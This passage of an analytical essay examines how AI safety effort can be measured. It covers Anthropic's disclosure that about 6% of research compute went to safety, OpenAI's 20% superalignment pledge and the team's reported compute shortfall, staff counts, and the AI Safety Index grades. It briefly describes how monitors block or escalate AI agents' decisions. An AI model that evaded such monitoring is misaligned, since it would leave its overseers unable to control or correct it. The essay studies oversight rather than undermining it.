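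These exclusions separate safety work from capabilities work, so they don't show whether the 6% covers only catastrophic risks or social harms too. A study of how a model treats job applicants of different races might count, because it would hardly make the model more capable. To recalculate the figure for catastrophic risks alone, a reader would need the compute used for each project, or at least for each type of harm. According to Park, outsiders would need Anthropic's category definitions and a chance to rerun its sorting program on a random sample even to check the current figure.

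Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't measure its whole safety effort. The hypothetical developer with 1,000 research staff had 114 people, or 11.4%, working on risks covered in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. If each of them used half as much compute as each of the other 886 staff, the 114 would use 6.0% of the research compute.

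A single week may also be atypical. Suppose a big training run used 40 of the 100 units that week. Once it finished, the same 6 units of safety research would make up 10% of the remaining 60.

News reports disagree about what a second figure in the disclosure, 12%, measures. IT之家 and Park describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-led research's share of all research compute, which would not measure safety work at all. Neither version makes 12% Anthropic's overall safety share. The Chinese and Korean version seems more likely, since the two reports agree and appeared within a day of the disclosure. It can only be right if AI-led research used no more than about half of the research compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% total for safety.

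### Changing the denominator

Anthropic's denominator is research and development compute, which excludes compute used to answer customers' questions. Larsen and Dean show how much this can matter with an invented example of a company's disclosure. In it, 64% of the company's compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to safeguard classifiers, while 7% is idle. Most of the rest serves customers. Like Anthropic, they don't count work that serves both safety and capabilities as safety. The shares below are calculated from their example, with "other research" counted as safety research.

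| Work counted as safety | Denominator | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Other research | All compute in use | 4.3% |
| Other research | All compute | 4.0% |
| Other research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |

A slowdown in AI development would change the share too. In another of their examples, a company that has agreed to slow down spends 20% of its compute on capabilities research. If it kept other research at 4% of all compute, that work's share of research compute would rise from about 6% to about 17%, with no extra safety work. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate a slowdown.

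Growth in total compute can offset a fall in safety's share. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the July week was typical, safety's 6% share would be at most about $600 million, because part of the total pays for serving customers. At fourfold growth, Anthropic could halve safety's share over a year and still double the compute that safety research gets. A falling share of compute or publications is therefore weak evidence that safety work is shrinking.

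Larsen and Dean propose regular disclosures, perhaps every two weeks, that an outside auditor would check. A company would log each computing job and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

Readers could use those descriptions to roughly recalculate the share under another definition. If six of the 30 projects dealt only with bias or privacy, a reader could reduce a 6% share by about a fifth, to 4.8%. Because the sample is so small, the true proportion of bias and privacy work could plausibly be between 10% and 37%, so the share under the narrower definition could be between about 3.8% and 5.4%.

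Larsen and Dean think stronger audits could limit errors to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is more than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example. An audit could then confirm a large slowdown but be too imprecise to confirm how much compute went to safety.

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is sensible for limiting AI progress, but not for counting safety work. Ten people who write the argument that a model is safe to release may use almost no compute and still decide whether the company releases it.

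### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023. It set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date".

The 20% covered less than a definition of safety limited to catastrophic risks would. OpenAI described its work on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance as separate from the new team's, so a project to stop people from making biological weapons would not have counted.

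OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured at the time, not 20% of everything it would later use. Its compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to You. A company that had secured 100 units of compute would, under such a pledge, promise 20 of them to safety. If it used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, it would use 4,000 units over four years, and the 20 would be 0.5% of the total. People who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" expected far more than OpenAI had promised.

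Even so, the team seems to have got less compute than OpenAI had promised. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to giving it 20%. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing how much the team received, which is a good reason for disclosures that outsiders can check.

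### Staff and spending

Companies seldom publish how many people work on safety, and former employees' estimates cover only parts of a company. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune that departures had cut the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence from about 30 to about 16. His estimate did not include the people who handle fraud, abuse or privacy, so it is not comparable with a figure from another company that includes its trust and safety department.

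The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives some information about teams. The institute sent companies a nine-question survey on their safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Reviewers credited Alibaba with a safety strategy that spans its Qwen model team and its security team. Counting the staff of both teams requires knowing what the security team does, because people who protect Alibaba's servers from hackers should count as AI safety staff only if their work also protects its models or the people who use them.

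The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. This is some evidence of neglect, but weaker than if xAI had answered the survey and reported no team. Staff counts should list xAI's figure as "unknown", not zero.

Securities filings do not supply the missing figures, because American accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety. The wording of a filing is also a poor guide to a company's safety work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. But the filing was meant for investors, and a company that wants their money has reason to sound like an ordinary business. Mowshowitz also puts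 Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so even a large safety budget would look tiny as a share of them.

In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) measures its progress against five aims. Two concern AI safety: solving its technical problems, and making it a universal, legally supported practice. The other three are stronger democracy and global stability, wider prosperity, and benefits that everyone shares. Work to protect elections from AI-generated propaganda could fit under democracy, so counting only the two safety aims might miss it, even though a definition of safety that includes such harms would cover it.

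Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Park reports that at one point that month, about 30,000 AI agents were active at once on a single internal platform.

People do only a small part of the work of overseeing these agents. Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions that agents made in August, and its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only about 50 reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. A few employees could read those 50, so a staff count would understate this work. A compute count would capture it better if it included monitoring as well as research.

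### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index grades how responsibly companies behave. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded each company in six domains, made up of 37 indicators:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities;
- current harms, such as scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy and military use;
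- safety frameworks, the companies' policies for managing severe risks;
- existential safety, such as plans for controlling highly advanced AI and research on how to do so;
- governance and accountability, such as protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing, such as reporting serious incidents.

The experts decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus raises or lowers the grade by about a third of a point.

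The institute scores current harms and existential safety separately, so readers can see how much a company's ranking depends on each. The last three columns of the table are averages of the published letter grades, with equal weight for each domain.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Current harms | Existential safety | All six domains | Without current harms | Without existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
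| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | 1.95 | 1.94 | 2.14 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | F | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | F | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | F | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
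| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Dropping the current harms domain leaves the top four in the same order but moves xAI from seventh to fifth, above Alibaba and Z.ai. Those two companies each have a C− for current harms, their best grade in any domain, while xAI has an F. DeepSeek also loses its lead over Mistral.

The change near the bottom of the ranking is within rounding error. The averages of the letter grades are all lower than the published scores, probably because the institute averaged more exact numbers. With all six domains included, these averages put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, although Z.ai leads by 0.01 in the published scores. If the six domains have equal weight, removing the current-harms grade from the published scores also puts xAI fifth, with 0.78 against 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.70 for Alibaba. But xAI's F for current harms could stand for a score slightly above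 zero, and a score of 0.5 would put it back in seventh place.

Averaging the letter grades without existential safety gives the same ranking as averaging all six. Six of the nine companies have an F in that domain, so it can't separate them. It helps separate the top three from the rest, but they would lead without it. Current harms, by contrast, is the only domain in which Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta.

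Dropping the current harms domain is only a rough way to switch from a broad to a narrow definition of safety, because parts of it also concern catastrophic risk. One of its indicators is whether a company protects its model's safeguards against fine-tuning, a form of further training that someone could use to make a model help with weapons. Some of its benchmarks also mix everyday harms with dangerous requests.

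The index's definition has also widened. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute added two indicators under current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. A company's grade could therefore fall between editions without any change in its conduct. This may have contributed to xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh, although the reviewers also criticised gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

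### Why a grade does not measure effort

The index mostly grades what companies publish, promise and do, not how much they spend on safety. A company can improve its information-sharing grade by publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), which takes hardly any staff time. Signing the EU's Code of Practice and endorsing a public statement on superintelligence also count. Only a few of the 37 indicators, such as the one on technical safety research, come close to measuring effort, but they concern the research a company produces more than the staff and compute behind it.

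Grades can also fall while effort stays the same. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Abandoning such a pledge may make a company more dangerous without reducing the number of researchers on its safety teams.

More effort may not raise a grade, either. Some reviewers doubted the value of interpretability and of monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A company that doubled its interpretability team might improve its existential safety grade only a little, even though its safety staff would have grown under most definitions.

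The experts also graded companies against absolute standards, without adjusting for size. A small company that put a fifth of its staff into safety could score lower than a much larger one that put in a twentieth, because the larger company could still run more tests, hire more outside reviewers and write a more detailed safety framework.
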